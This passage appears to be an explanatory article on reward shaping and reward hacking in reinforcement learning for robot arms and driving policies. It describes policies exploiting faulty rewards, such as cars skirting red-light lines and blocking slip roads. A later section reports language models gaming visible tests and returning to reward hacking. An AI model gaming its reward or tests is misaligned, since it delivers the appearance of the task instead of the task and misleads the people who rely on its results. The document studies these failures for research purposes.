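Many hints used in practice reward the machine at every step for being in a good position, whereas a potential rewards it for reaching a better one. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of humanoid robots, calls the first kind direct reward shaping. Roach's reward for matching a desired speed works this way, which is why a simulated car could collect it by waiting at red lights. Direct shaping can also be harmless, as with NVIDIA's distance-based reward for inserting gears, which is highest when the gear is fully in place.

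### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem concerns the best possible policy, but a real robot may have only an hour or two to find a good one. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given these hints makes the same updates as a learner without them that starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. A potential therefore acts as a first guess at how valuable each state is. Experience can correct a bad guess, but this takes time.

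The ideal guess would be the true value of each state. In the earlier peg example, those values were 0.98 above the hole, 0.99 touching the rim and 1.00 when aligned. If the designers used them as potentials with γ at 0.99, the shaping reward would be 0 for moving from above the hole to the rim, about −0.01 for each step spent waiting above the hole, and −0.99 for a jam that ended the attempt at the rim. The learner would receive a penalty for each mistake immediately, instead of waiting for credit to spread backwards over many attempts.

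Designers rarely know the true values, so they estimate them. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, a simulated agent crossed a grid and received a reward of −1 for each move. Each attempted move went in the intended direction 80% of the time, so the researchers estimated the number of moves remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

A reasonable estimate can still discourage a necessary step. When a peg jams, the robot has to pull it partway out before trying again at a better angle. If the potential rises as the peg goes deeper, pulling it out incurs a penalty. The robot recovers the loss when it pushes the peg back in, so an optimal policy still pulls the peg out. Early in training, however, the robot may have experienced the penalty but not the success that follows. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their method. They expect a similar problem when a robot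 can attach four table legs in any order but the demonstrations show only one order.

The proof also depends on what happens when an attempt ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an attempt can end in either of two states. The better one has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the worse one has no reward but a potential of 1,000. If the attempt starts in a state with zero potential and γ is 0.99, reaching the better state earns 100 + 9.9 = 109.9 points. Reaching the worse one earns 990, so the hints have changed which policy is optimal.

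Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends, including when time runs out. An arm that runs out of time 20 cm from the socket then receives 0 − (−20) = 20 points on its last step. An arm that inserts the peg also collects 20 points in hints along the way, so the only remaining difference between them is the 100 points for insertion.

Hints need the same care when several policies learn together, as they may in simulated traffic. Researchers want the hints to preserve the *Nash equilibria*, the combinations of policies in which no driver can do better by changing only its own policy. Potential-based hints preserve them, but Grześ shows that a nonzero potential at the end of an episode can create a new one.

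The theorem also holds when the original reward is wrong, so potential-based hints do not correct the error. Knox and colleagues estimated that the roundabout reward gave 651.5 more points for crashing halfway than for staying parked. The hints would shift both totals by the same amount, so the gap would remain.

### Learned potentials on robot arms

The distance to a socket is easy to use as a potential when the robot can measure it. It is much harder to write a potential that uses camera images to track progress in unscrewing a light bulb, so recent systems learn one from recordings.

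Xu and colleagues' system, FLORA, needs five demonstrations of a task. Software tracks points on the gripper, the object and the target in three dimensions. A language model then writes a short program that converts the points' positions into a progress score, and a search procedure tunes the numbers in the program. This takes one to eight hours per task, before the robot starts practising. The progress score serves as the potential.

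The team tested FLORA on a real arm against a reward given only for success and against ReWiND, a reward model trained on recordings of many robot tasks. The table shows how many of 20 trials succeeded after 20, 40 and 60 minutes of training.

| Task | Success reward only | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a box | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Insert a peg | 0, 0, 8 | 5, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 |
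| Unscrew a bulb | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 9 |

The dense rewards clearly saved time, and FLORA was the only method that unscrewed the bulb. But learning from a success reward isn't always this slow. Everett and colleagues' arm used one to learn its peg task in less than 20 minutes. It started with 20 demonstrations, though, while Xu and colleagues' peg policies started with five. The pegs and learning methods also differed, but a few more demonstrations might provide some of the benefit of a learned potential.

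The learned program also worked under new conditions. Xu and colleagues moved the box, turned the camera by nearly 45 degrees or substituted a different box, then reused the program to train new policies to open the box. After 30 minutes of training, each policy succeeded in 15 to 20 of 20 trials. Policies trained with only a success reward never succeeded.

Xu and colleagues found that the standard formula made training unstable on difficult simulated tasks. They attribute this to the hints cancelling out. A robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment ends up with nearly the same return as one that never grasped it. FLORA therefore adds rewards for reaching milestones, which the robot keeps even if it later loses progress.

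Xu and colleagues prove that the milestones also preserve the optimal policies, but they assume that rewards continue indefinitely. In an attempt that ends, Grześ's condition would require the robot to give back the milestone rewards on the last step, and the two failures would again have the same return. If the robot keeps the rewards, getting further before failing scores higher, but the guarantee no longer applies. Xu and colleagues also claim that their design eliminates reward hacking, which is too strong because potential-based hints preserve any error in the signal that marks success.

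In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when reward shaping lacks the theorem's guarantee. They trained a model on about 3,400 hours of video to score progress from 0 to 1, then used the score as a potential. Their full system averaged 85.0% success on three real tasks. Without the policy-invariant form, success fell to 41.3% because the robot learned to reach a good-enough state and then stall.

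The team considers a reward of Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which leaves out γ. Under this reward, a robot loses nothing by holding still at a progress score of 0.9. Under the correct formula with γ at 0.99, it loses 0.009 per step, which would add up to all 0.9 after discounting if it stalled forever. When progress is the only reward, trying to finish can also lower the robot's expected reward. Finishing adds 0.1, while dropping the part and returning to the start loses 0.9. Ignoring discounting and any later recovery, the robot should try to finish only if it expects to succeed more than 90% of the time.

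Tan and colleagues also compared their system with reinforcement learning from a success reward. On ten simulated tasks, the final success rates were almost equal, at 81.0% and 79.9%, but the system with hints needed 395 attempts instead of 560 to get close to its final rate. This is consistent with the theorem, since the hints should speed up learning without changing which behavior is best. On eight real tasks, the gap in success rates was much larger, 95.2% against 68.0%, but the comparison system used a different training method, so the hints may not explain the whole gap.

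The system also treats a task as complete when the progress model's score reaches 0.95. If the model gives 0.96 to a part that isn't fully seated, the robot receives the reward for success. The theorem then guarantees only that the hints won't steer the robot away from this mistaken goal.

### Hints in driving rewards

Driving researchers have made much less use of the theorem. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed, and arguable cases in another two. The hints included rewards for passing other vehicles and steering straight, and penalties for changing lanes or overlapping the oncoming lane. These hints can discourage good driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, makes a car less likely to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

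Knox and colleagues closely examined eight of the 13 papers. None of the eight explicitly separated the hints from the true reward or discussed whether the hints preserved the optimal policies. Most also judged their trained policies by measures other than the return. When such a policy crashes often, readers can't easily tell whether it learned badly or learned what the reward favoured. Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward and the hints separately and reporting the return for each.

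Shaping can also do harm while appearing to work. A policy may learn faster with the hints, so the designers keep them without realising that they have lowered the best performance it can reach. Only one of the eight papers discussed this problem. Jaritz and colleagues (2018) reported that their racing-game car did not find the best path because their reward kept it near the centre of the track. Racing drivers use the full width of the track to take corners faster, but this car lost reward whenever it left the centre, and more training would not have changed that.

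## Reward hacking in robots and cars

A racing car rewarded for keeping to the centre of the track only loses some time. Other faulty rewards lead to reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score for behaviour that does not serve the purpose of the task at all.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, a policy that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers used the points as the reward because they assumed a high score would mean a good race. The policy instead steered the boat in circles in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

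DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, which would make this a loop like the bicycle's. In OpenAI's account, however, the points were the game's own score, and the game gave no direct reward for progress around the course. So the researchers' mistake was choosing a main reward that measured the wrong thing, rather than adding a bad shaping reward to a sound one.

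In an early example from a 2017 study by Popov and colleagues, a simulated robot arm had to stack bricks (cited in Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*). The reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. If the bricks are 5 cm tall, turning one upside down on the table raises its bottom face by 5 cm, just as placing it on another brick would, and is much easier.

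### Two formal definitions

These cases are obvious failures, but a definition also has to deal with less obvious ones. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare the training reward with a *true reward*, which is the intended objective expressed as a number. They call two rewards *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

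J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Suppose a robot receives 1 point for each peg it seats, while its owner wants pegs that are seated and undamaged. If each goal is written as a reward, J₁ and J₂ are a policy's average returns under the two rewards.

| Policy | Pegs seated (training reward) | Pegs seated undamaged (true reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 90% |
| Forceful | 95% | 85% |

Switching from the careful policy to the forceful one raises the training return from 0.90 to 0.95 but lowers the true return from 0.90 to 0.85, so the two rewards are hackable.

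Almost every imperfect reward can be hacked. Skalse and colleagues proved that if policies can choose actions with any probabilities, a training reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The proof relies on the fact that a return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. Each policy can therefore be treated as a point with those frequencies as its coordinates, and the return increases fastest in a fixed direction set by the reward. If the two rewards have different directions, some small change in policy always raises one return and lowers the other.

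A simplified reward can be safe when the robot has only a few options. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1 point. Rewarding the robot only for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a choice of rooms that earns more reward is never worth less to the owner. Rewarding it only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would value twice as highly.

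The definition is deliberately strict. It counts a pair of policies even if training would never produce either one. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the definition too restrictive and propose one that starts from a *base policy*, such as a model of ordinary human driving. The training reward must be a reasonable stand-in for the true reward, meaning that it correlates with the true reward across the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking then occurs if a policy trained on that reward has a lower true return than the base policy.

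Suppose a factory already uses the careful policy, and further training produces the forceful one. The careful policy never damages a peg, so in its data the two rewards are identical and perfectly correlated. The forceful policy lowers the true return, so this is reward hacking, but the factory could not have detected the risk from that correlation because the data contained no damaged pegs. If the factory had been using an older policy that seated only 60% of pegs, the forceful policy would increase the true return and would not count as hacking, although the two rewards would still be hackable.

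Opryshko and colleagues apply the idea to a single change of policy. They define a training update as inducing reward hacking if it raises the training return and lowers the true return, so a change from the careful policy to the forceful one always counts. A factory manager deciding whether to install a new policy will probably find it most useful to compare it with the current one. An engineer checking a reward before training has no new policy to compare, and can learn more by looking for pairs of policies that the reward ranks in the wrong order.

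### Driving round the red line

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes reward hacking in a driving policy that researchers at the University of Tartu eventually want to use in a real car. They trained it by self-play, as in Gigaflow, on a simulated map with 436 km of the city's lanes. The map represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the road, and a car that touches the line while it is red loses up to 1 point. The line spans only the lane that enters the junction. Some cars learned to steer into the oncoming lane, go around the line and drive through the junction on red without a penalty.

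The team found this while testing the policy in the CARLA simulator, where it ran red lights on the Longest6 routes about 70 times as often as Gigaflow did. They watched recordings of 110 red-light violations and 117 stop-sign violations.

| Violation | What the car did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Red light | Crossed the line before it turned red, but was not fully inside the junction when the light changed | About 84% |
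| Red light | Went round the line through the oncoming lane | About 16% |
| Stop sign | Did not stop, but had no vehicle to yield to | 62% |
| Stop sign | Yielded to another vehicle, but stopped before or after the sign | 24% |
| Stop sign | Did not stop and created a dangerous situation | 14% |

Reward hacking therefore explains about 18 of the 110 red-light violations. Most of the others came from a difference between the training reward and the evaluation metric. In training, a car could lose points only if its outline touched the line while the light was red. CARLA also records a violation if the light turns red after a car has crossed the line but before it has fully entered the junction. The policy could not learn CARLA's rule from its reward, so these violations are not evidence that it learned to cheat.

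The team suggests adding a penalty for driving through a junction while its light is red, wherever the car enters. They are puzzled that Gigaflow's policy had so few violations, since they believe Gigaflow handled traffic lights in a very similar way. One possible explanation is that Gigaflow's reward can include an extra, speed-dependent penalty for driving the wrong way, which is larger at higher speeds. Gigaflow's network was also about ten times larger, and its policy learned from 9,500 years of driving, compared with 57 years for the Tartu policy in these recordings.

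The stop-sign violations have a different cause. Tartu has far more yield signs than stop signs, and the team's map does not distinguish them, so the researchers treated every sign as a yield sign and did not penalize the car for passing one. A car that rolls through an empty junction is doing what they intended, even though CARLA counts it as a violation. The real failures are the 14% of violations, about 16, that created danger.

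Further tests suggest that the policy ignores the signs. The team set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one coming from a side road with a stop line. None ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them, even though it had priority. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome of only one encounter. The cars had learned to negotiate with copies of themselves, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

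The car also treated pedestrians inconsistently. It stopped for someone waiting at a crosswalk in 39% of 64 tests. When the pedestrian was already walking across, the car stopped in 14% of tests, passed behind the person in 71% and drove across in front of them in 15%. The reward contains no term for giving way to pedestrians. Passing closely behind someone avoids a collision and saves time, so training on this reward does little to encourage stopping, even if the close pass frightens the pedestrian.

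The car learned some good habits without a specific reward for them. In 128 tests that began in the wrong lane for a turn, it turned from the wrong lane only once. However, it usually changed lanes just one to three seconds before a left turn, which could surprise nearby drivers.

### What happens between the checkpoints

The red line had a gap in space, but a driving reward can also leave gaps in time. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identifies one in the rater feedback score, a measure used with Waymo's recordings of difficult driving scenes. People rate up to three possible paths for each scene, and the score depends on how closely the policy's planned path matches them. It checks the car's position only at 3 and 5 seconds into the plan.

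A policy trained on this score can drift off course where the path isn't checked. At 10 metres a second, a car travels 20 metres between the two checks, so a plan that swerves towards the kerb at 4 seconds and returns by 5 seconds can score as well as one that stays straight.

The score also uses whichever rated path gives the plan the best result. Lu and colleagues, who include researchers at the Chinese car maker Li Auto, worried that a policy could specialise in the paths that are easiest to match. Their repair changes both parts of the training reward. It checks positions at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds, and it combines all the rated paths instead of choosing the best match. The score at each moment becomes

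R = Σ wₚ yₚ dₚ

For each path p, y is the rating people gave it and d measures how closely the plan matches it, from 1 for a good match towards 0 for a poor one. The weights w add up to 1 and are proportional to exp(τy), so better-rated paths count for more. The number τ (tau) controls how strongly the ratings affect the weights.

Suppose people rated one path 9 and another 6, and a plan can match only one of them. Under the original rule, the plan scores 9 for matching the better path and 6 for matching the worse one. With τ at 0.3, the weights are 0.71 and 0.29, so the scores become 6.4 and 1.7. Matching the worse path now scores about a quarter as much as matching the better one, instead of two-thirds. The policy can't change the weights by choosing a different plan, because they depend only on the ratings.

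The team trained policies on several versions of the reward and tested them on 100 held-out driving sequences, using the original score.

| Training reward | Best test score |
|---|---|
| Original | 7.990 |
| More checks only | 7.965 |
| Combined ratings only, τ = 1.0 | 8.147 |
| Both changes, τ = 1.0 | 8.130 |
| Both changes, τ = 0.3 | 8.211 |

Combining the ratings seems to have helped, but the extra checks did not raise the score. The test score still covers only 3 and 5 seconds, so an improvement at any other time would not raise it. The loophole follows from how the score works, but someone would have to measure the paths between the checks to find out how often policies exploited it and whether the repair stopped them.

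Lu and colleagues describe another result as a sign of reward hacking. One version of their policy kept improving on its training scenes while its score on held-out scenes fell. That pattern could equally be ordinary overfitting, in which a policy memorises its training examples. Both results used the same kind of score, so the drop doesn't show that high scores stopped reflecting good driving.

### Whether better policies hack more

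A weak policy may never find a loophole in its reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable policies do more damage with the same faulty reward. They wrote nine faulty training rewards for four simulations: motorway traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies of different sizes on each reward and measured the true reward separately. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

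| Simulation | Fault in the training reward | Did larger policies lower the true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces travel time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No |
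| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes, suddenly |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes, without a sudden drop |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Rewards survival and penalises shooting, in place of the game score | No |

In the clearest traffic case, the policy controls a few cars that have to join a motorway from a slip road, and a program imitating human drivers controls the rest. The designers want short journeys but reward a high average speed. Small policies merged and slowed the motorway traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged.

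Some made-up numbers illustrate this. Suppose 18 cars are on the motorway and two are waiting to join. If the two merge, all 20 cars travel at 17 metres a second. If they stay put, the other 18 travel at 20 metres a second and the average across all 20 is 18, so the reward rises. A 1 km journey takes every car about 59 seconds if the two merge, but an average of 110 seconds if they wait ten minutes before joining.

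Pan and colleagues worry most about sudden drops in the true reward. In four of their nine cases, the true reward held up as the policies grew, then collapsed past some threshold because the larger policies had switched to a different kind of behaviour. An engineer who tested only the smaller policies would have had little warning of the collapse.

They also varied forms of capability other than size. When they let the traffic policies choose accelerations more precisely, the training reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In Riverraid, with the reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger networks did no harm, but longer training did. Both rewards rose at first, and then the true reward declined.

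The results are better evidence for a warning than for a general law. Four of the nine faulty rewards did no harm as the policies grew. With the reward for surviving without shooting, larger policies flew better, survived longer and so scored more points in the actual game. The insulin case also depends on a debatable choice of true reward. Larger policies gave more insulin and reduced the patient's health risk, which counts as a failure only because Pan and colleagues judged the results from the view of a patient who wants the lowest expected cost.

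### Keeping close to normal driving

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition of reward hacking in the same kind of traffic simulation. Their base policy drove much as people do, and under it higher average speeds went with shorter journeys, so speed was a reasonable proxy. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation between the proxy and true rewards in their version of the task, but they measured it on the policies they were training rather than on human-like driving. Whether a reward looks like a good proxy therefore depends on which policy's driving is measured.

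The true reward was −2,280 under the base policy and −57,380 after training on average speed, about 25 times worse. People almost never stop indefinitely on a slip road, so the correlation in normal driving contained no information about what would happen if a car did.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for visiting situations that are rare under the base policy. Training maximises

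J − λ√χ²

where J is the training return and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. To calculate χ² (chi-squared), divide the share of time the new policy spends in each situation by the base policy's share, subtract 1, and average the results over the new policy's driving. Suppose the base policy has cars standing on the slip road 1% of the time. A policy that raises this to 2% has a χ² of about 0.01, while one that raises it to 20% has a χ² of about 3.6.

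With this penalty, the true reward reached −1,150, better than the base policy and close to the −930 of a policy trained directly on travel time. To get this result, the team tried several penalty strengths and picked the one with the best true reward, but engineers who could measure the true reward that easily could train on it instead.

SPACeR, the self-play method that ties cars to a model of human driving, penalises unusual actions rather than unusual situations. In the traffic task, this kind of penalty worked almost as well as penalising unusual situations, with a true reward of −1,290, but in the insulin simulation it failed to improve on the base policy. Giving slightly too little insulin at each step looks almost normal, but the small differences accumulate until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. A car that drifts a few centimetres further from its lane every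 second would pose the same problem.

### Later evidence on capability

Later evidence on Pan and colleagues' claim comes mainly from language models, and much of it suggests the opposite. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding models visible tests and then checked their programs with hidden ones. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests. Stronger models' scores dropped less on the hidden tests, though every model still did worse on them. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that Anthropic's more capable reasoning models hacked less often, but could not rule out that the hacking had merely moved to harder tasks. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studied models that answer questions about images, the hacking rate under the better of two rewards fell from 25.5% for the smallest model to 11.9% for the largest.

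*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) gives Pan and colleagues some support. In its coding task, visible hacking appeared only in models that were above a certain size and could also predict what the automatic checker would accept.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a study of when language models return to reward hacking, may help to reconcile these results. Models that had begun to solve problems properly went back to cheating if proper solutions earned too little reward. With easier problems, one of the two models never went back. Both went back sooner when the researchers limited how many correct answers could count in each update.

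More capable policies are better at finding loopholes, but they are also better at doing the job properly. On a coding task, a correct program passes every test, so a model that can write one has less to gain from cheating. In the motorway task, blocking the slip road will beat even the most skilful merging if it gives a higher average speed. More capable policies are therefore likely to hack more when the hack scores higher than the best honest behaviour, and less when the hack is only a shortcut for policies that can't do the task. This is an inference from very different experiments, and a study that trained robots of varying ability on both kinds of reward could test it. Gigaflow's larger policy ran far fewer red lights than the Tartu policies, which is compatible with this inference.

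### Failures that look similar

A machine can behave badly for reasons that have nothing to do with a faulty reward, and the remedy depends on the reason.

In *simulator exploitation*, a policy benefits from something that could not happen in reality. In the Tartu team's early experiments, cars took sharp bends at impossible speeds because the simulator did not limit their tyres' grip. Rewarding a car for reaching its next waypoint quickly is reasonable, and changing that reward would not have corrected the physics, so the team limited the friction. A car that enters a bend too fast now runs wide. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated two-legged runner, Half-Cheetah, that learned to cartwheel so fast that it broke the simulator. Some of Pan and colleagues' Riverraid policies used a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while its survival time kept increasing.

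*AI Finds A Way* (2026) counts such cases as reward hacking. It distinguishes flawed rewards from flawed environments but calls the boundary between them fuzzy. The red line in Tartu shows why, because an engineer could fix the problem either by changing the reward to penalize being in the junction on red or by changing the map so that the line spans the whole road.

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when the reward is right but the policy learns the wrong aim from it. For example, a robot arm might have to plug a cable into whichever of two identical ports has a green label. It is rewarded only for using the correct port, but in every training scene that port happens to be on the left. "Use the green port" and "use the left port" earn the same reward during training, so the arm may learn either. If a factory later installs a panel with the green port on the right, the arm may smoothly plug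 the cable into the wrong one. Training scenes with the green port on either side would probably have prevented this, but a better reward would not have.

The most ordinary explanation for a failure is that the policy drives badly. The Tartu team examined 56 failures in Waymax, the simulator that uses recorded traffic. In 14% of them, a car close to the edge of the road turned away too sharply and its rear end hit the edge. The policy gained nothing by this. With the team's test settings, the training reward deducts 1.5 points for hitting the edge at 5 metres a second, and the attempt ends.

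### A test for the reward

Engineers can often separate these explanations by comparing the bad behaviour with a corrected version that starts from the same situation. The corrected version can come from a human operator, a conventional planner or a few edits to the recording. The engineers then calculate the discounted return of both versions under the training reward. If the bad behaviour has the higher return, the reward ranks the two the wrong way round, as in Skalse and colleagues' definition.

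| Failure | Example | Does the bad behaviour score higher? | What to change first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Cars block the slip road | Yes | The reward |
| Simulator exploitation | Car corners at an impossible speed | Yes, but only in the simulator | The simulator |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Arm uses the left port instead of the green one | No | The range of training scenes |
| Incompetence | Car's rear end hits the road edge | No | The training, the network or the sensors |

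If the bad behaviour earns more reward than the corrected version, repeating it in a more accurate simulator or on the real machine shows whether it depends on false physics. If the corrected version earns more, the machine may have learned the wrong aim or may be incompetent, and its behaviour in its original training scenes helps to tell which. An arm that has learned the wrong aim succeeds in those scenes and skilfully does the wrong thing elsewhere, while an incompetent arm is likely to fumble in both.

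A hack and the intended behaviour sometimes earn similar returns. In the brick example, flipping and stacking raise the bottom face by the same amount, but flipping is quicker, so it earns a higher discounted return. It is harder to tell whether the Tartu cars' detour earns more than waiting at the light. Waiting delays every remaining waypoint, each worth 0.25 points. Going round the line avoids the delay, but the reward also includes a penalty for facing the wrong way, which at its highest setting subtracts 0.25 points a second. If that penalty applies in the oncoming lane, a one-second detour past a light with ten seconds left could earn more than waiting, while a long detour past a light about to change would earn less. The team identified the hack by watching recordings, and calculating both returns would show how much more the detour earns, if it does.

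The test works only if somebody has noticed the bad behaviour or thought of it in advance, as Knox and colleagues did when they compared a crash with a parked car. A poor correction can also make the result misleading. If the corrected car waits at the light and then stalls, its low return is weak evidence about whether the reward favours waiting.

Opryshko and colleagues automate a related comparison during training. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, their system briefly trains two copies of the policy, one with that experience and one without. It then scores both using its current estimates of rewards and values, and discards the experience if learning from it lowers the score. In one test, a simulated arm had to reach a target but could also collect 50 points by holding its tip in a small region elsewhere. An ordinary learner went for the 50 points, while the new system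 did about as well at the real task as a policy trained on the true reward.

The method must start with data that contain no hacking, so that the first estimates reflect the real task. Random movements were enough for the arm because they rarely triggered the bonus. They would be less suitable for a task with bricks, which a randomly moving arm can easily knock over.

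## Rewards judged by sensors, learned models and people

The simulated cars that blocked the slip road received the reward their designers had written, but the rule itself was wrong. A good rule can also fail if the outcome it rewards is measured badly. "Reward a completed grasp" is a good rule for a robot that picks up parts, but the robot's training reward has to come from a camera program, a force sensor or a person watching a video, and any of these can report a grasp that did not happen.

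### How a small error rate grows

Suppose engineers test a success classifier on recorded attempts and find that it wrongly passes 2% of the failures. That rate may not hold during training, because training changes which failures occur.

In a made-up example, a robot tries to grasp a part 1,000 times early in training. It succeeds 10 times and plainly misses 970 times. In the other 20 attempts, it closes its fingers just behind the part, which looks like a grasp from the camera's position. The classifier labels both the real and the false grasps as successes, so it mislabels 20 of the 990 failures, or about 2%. If each round of training doubles the frequency of rewarded behaviours relative to plain misses, the figures change as follows:

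| Rounds of training | Success rate according to the classifier | True success rate | Share of failures the classifier passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 20% | 7% | 14% |
| 6 | 66% | 22% | 57% |
| 9 | 94% | 31% | 91% |
| 12 | 99% | 33% | 99% |

The classifier makes the same mistake on the same kind of image throughout training. By the end, it labels nearly every failure a success because nearly all the remaining failures are false grasps. Real and false grasps earn the same reward, so training favours neither. If false grasps are quicker, discounting gives them a higher return, and the true success rate could fall.

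The error rate grows only if the robot can repeat the mistake. If random flicker in the images caused the classifier's errors, no behaviour would reliably trigger them and the rate would stay near 2%.

Having a person review the attempts the classifier passed would have exposed the problem before training began, since 20 of the first 30 were actually failures. Engineers can therefore learn more by having a person review a sample of the rewarded attempts than by measuring the error rate on failures. They can then add the false successes to the classifier's training images, as the HIL-SERL team did when its classifier made mistakes.

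### A hand in front of the camera

People can also judge a robot's attempts, though they can misjudge them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots without a hand-written reward. A person compared pairs of short clips of a robot and chose the better one in each. A reward model learned from these choices, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy on the model's output. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

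The reward model gives each step of a clip a reward. If R_A and R_B are the totals for clips A and B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)]

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) also uses to train robots. If A's total is 3 and B's is 2, the model predicts that a person will choose A 73% of the time. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. This loss is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if the person chooses B, so an unlikely answer changes the model more.

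The predicted preference between two clips depends only on the difference between their total rewards. If the clips are equally long, adding 1 to the reward for every step leaves that difference unchanged, but it would encourage a policy to prolong its attempts, while subtracting 1 would encourage it to end them early. Comparisons of equally long clips therefore can't determine how much the robot should value time.

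In one of the team's tasks, a simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object. According to OpenAI's account, the hand instead hovered between the camera and the object, so it only seemed to be grasping it. The evaluators saw a flat image and couldn't judge depth. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made distances easier to see.

The reward model had learned what people preferred, so more comparisons from the same camera would have made it more confident in the mistake. The formula allows for inconsistent answers, but evaluators who are all misled by the same illusion answer consistently, so adding a second camera would have helped more than adding a second evaluator.

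Researchers studying preference learning can easily miss this kind of failure. In the main experiments by Cao and colleagues, for example, a program that knew the true reward made the comparisons, so the camera angle could not affect them.

### Scoring progress from images

Asking people about every attempt is slow, so several teams have trained *vision-language reward models*. These use camera images and a written instruction to score how well the robot is doing. The teams start from large models that have already learned to relate images to text, hoping that one reward model will work for many tasks.

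*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scores progress after every frame. It divides progress into ten bands between 0 and 1, gives each band a probability, and uses the weighted average as the score. A separate output estimates whether the task is complete.

In a successful recording of T frames, frame t gets the progress label t/T. If a demonstrator spends the first half of the recording lining up a peg, the task is labeled half done (0.5) before the peg touches the hole.

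Elapsed time is not a useful measure of progress in a failed attempt, because the robot may get close and then drop the object. Liang and colleagues therefore also show the model pairs of videos and train it to identify the one that better completes the task. The pairs contrast a success with a failure, a video of the right task with one of a different task, or a normal video with one that partly runs backwards.

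The team tested what these comparisons contributed, using recordings of scenes, and in some cases robots, that were not in the training data. The ranking score in the table measures how well the model puts failed, partly successful and successful attempts in order, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 means no relation to the correct order.

| Training | Correlation with time in successful videos | Ranking score | Average gap in final score between success and failure |
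|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The first column hardly changes. A model can track progress in successful videos almost perfectly while giving failures nearly the same final score as successes, and a policy trained on it would gain little extra reward for finishing the job. Correlation on successful videos is a common test of these models, but it does not detect false rewards.

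*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) scores an attempt only once, when it ends, from 1 for no success to 5 for perfect completion. Most robot datasets contain few failures, so the team created some by changing the instructions paired with videos. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success for that task, a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf", and a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". The team also cut successful videos short. Leaving out both kinds of example raised the average error of the team's smaller model from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

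The larger RoboReward model had an average error of 0.67 points, the lowest of 22 models. GPT-5 mini, a general model from OpenAI, was close behind at 0.69, and Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 was at 0.91. These general models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The average gives equal weight to scores that are too high and scores that are too low, although a robot is much more likely to repeat a failure that scored 5 than one that scored 2.

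Lee and colleagues also compared learned rewards with rewards given by a person on a real robot arm. Each policy started from the same imitation-trained model and had the same amount of practice.

| Source of reward | Moved toy monkey to towel | Opened drawer |
|---|---|---|
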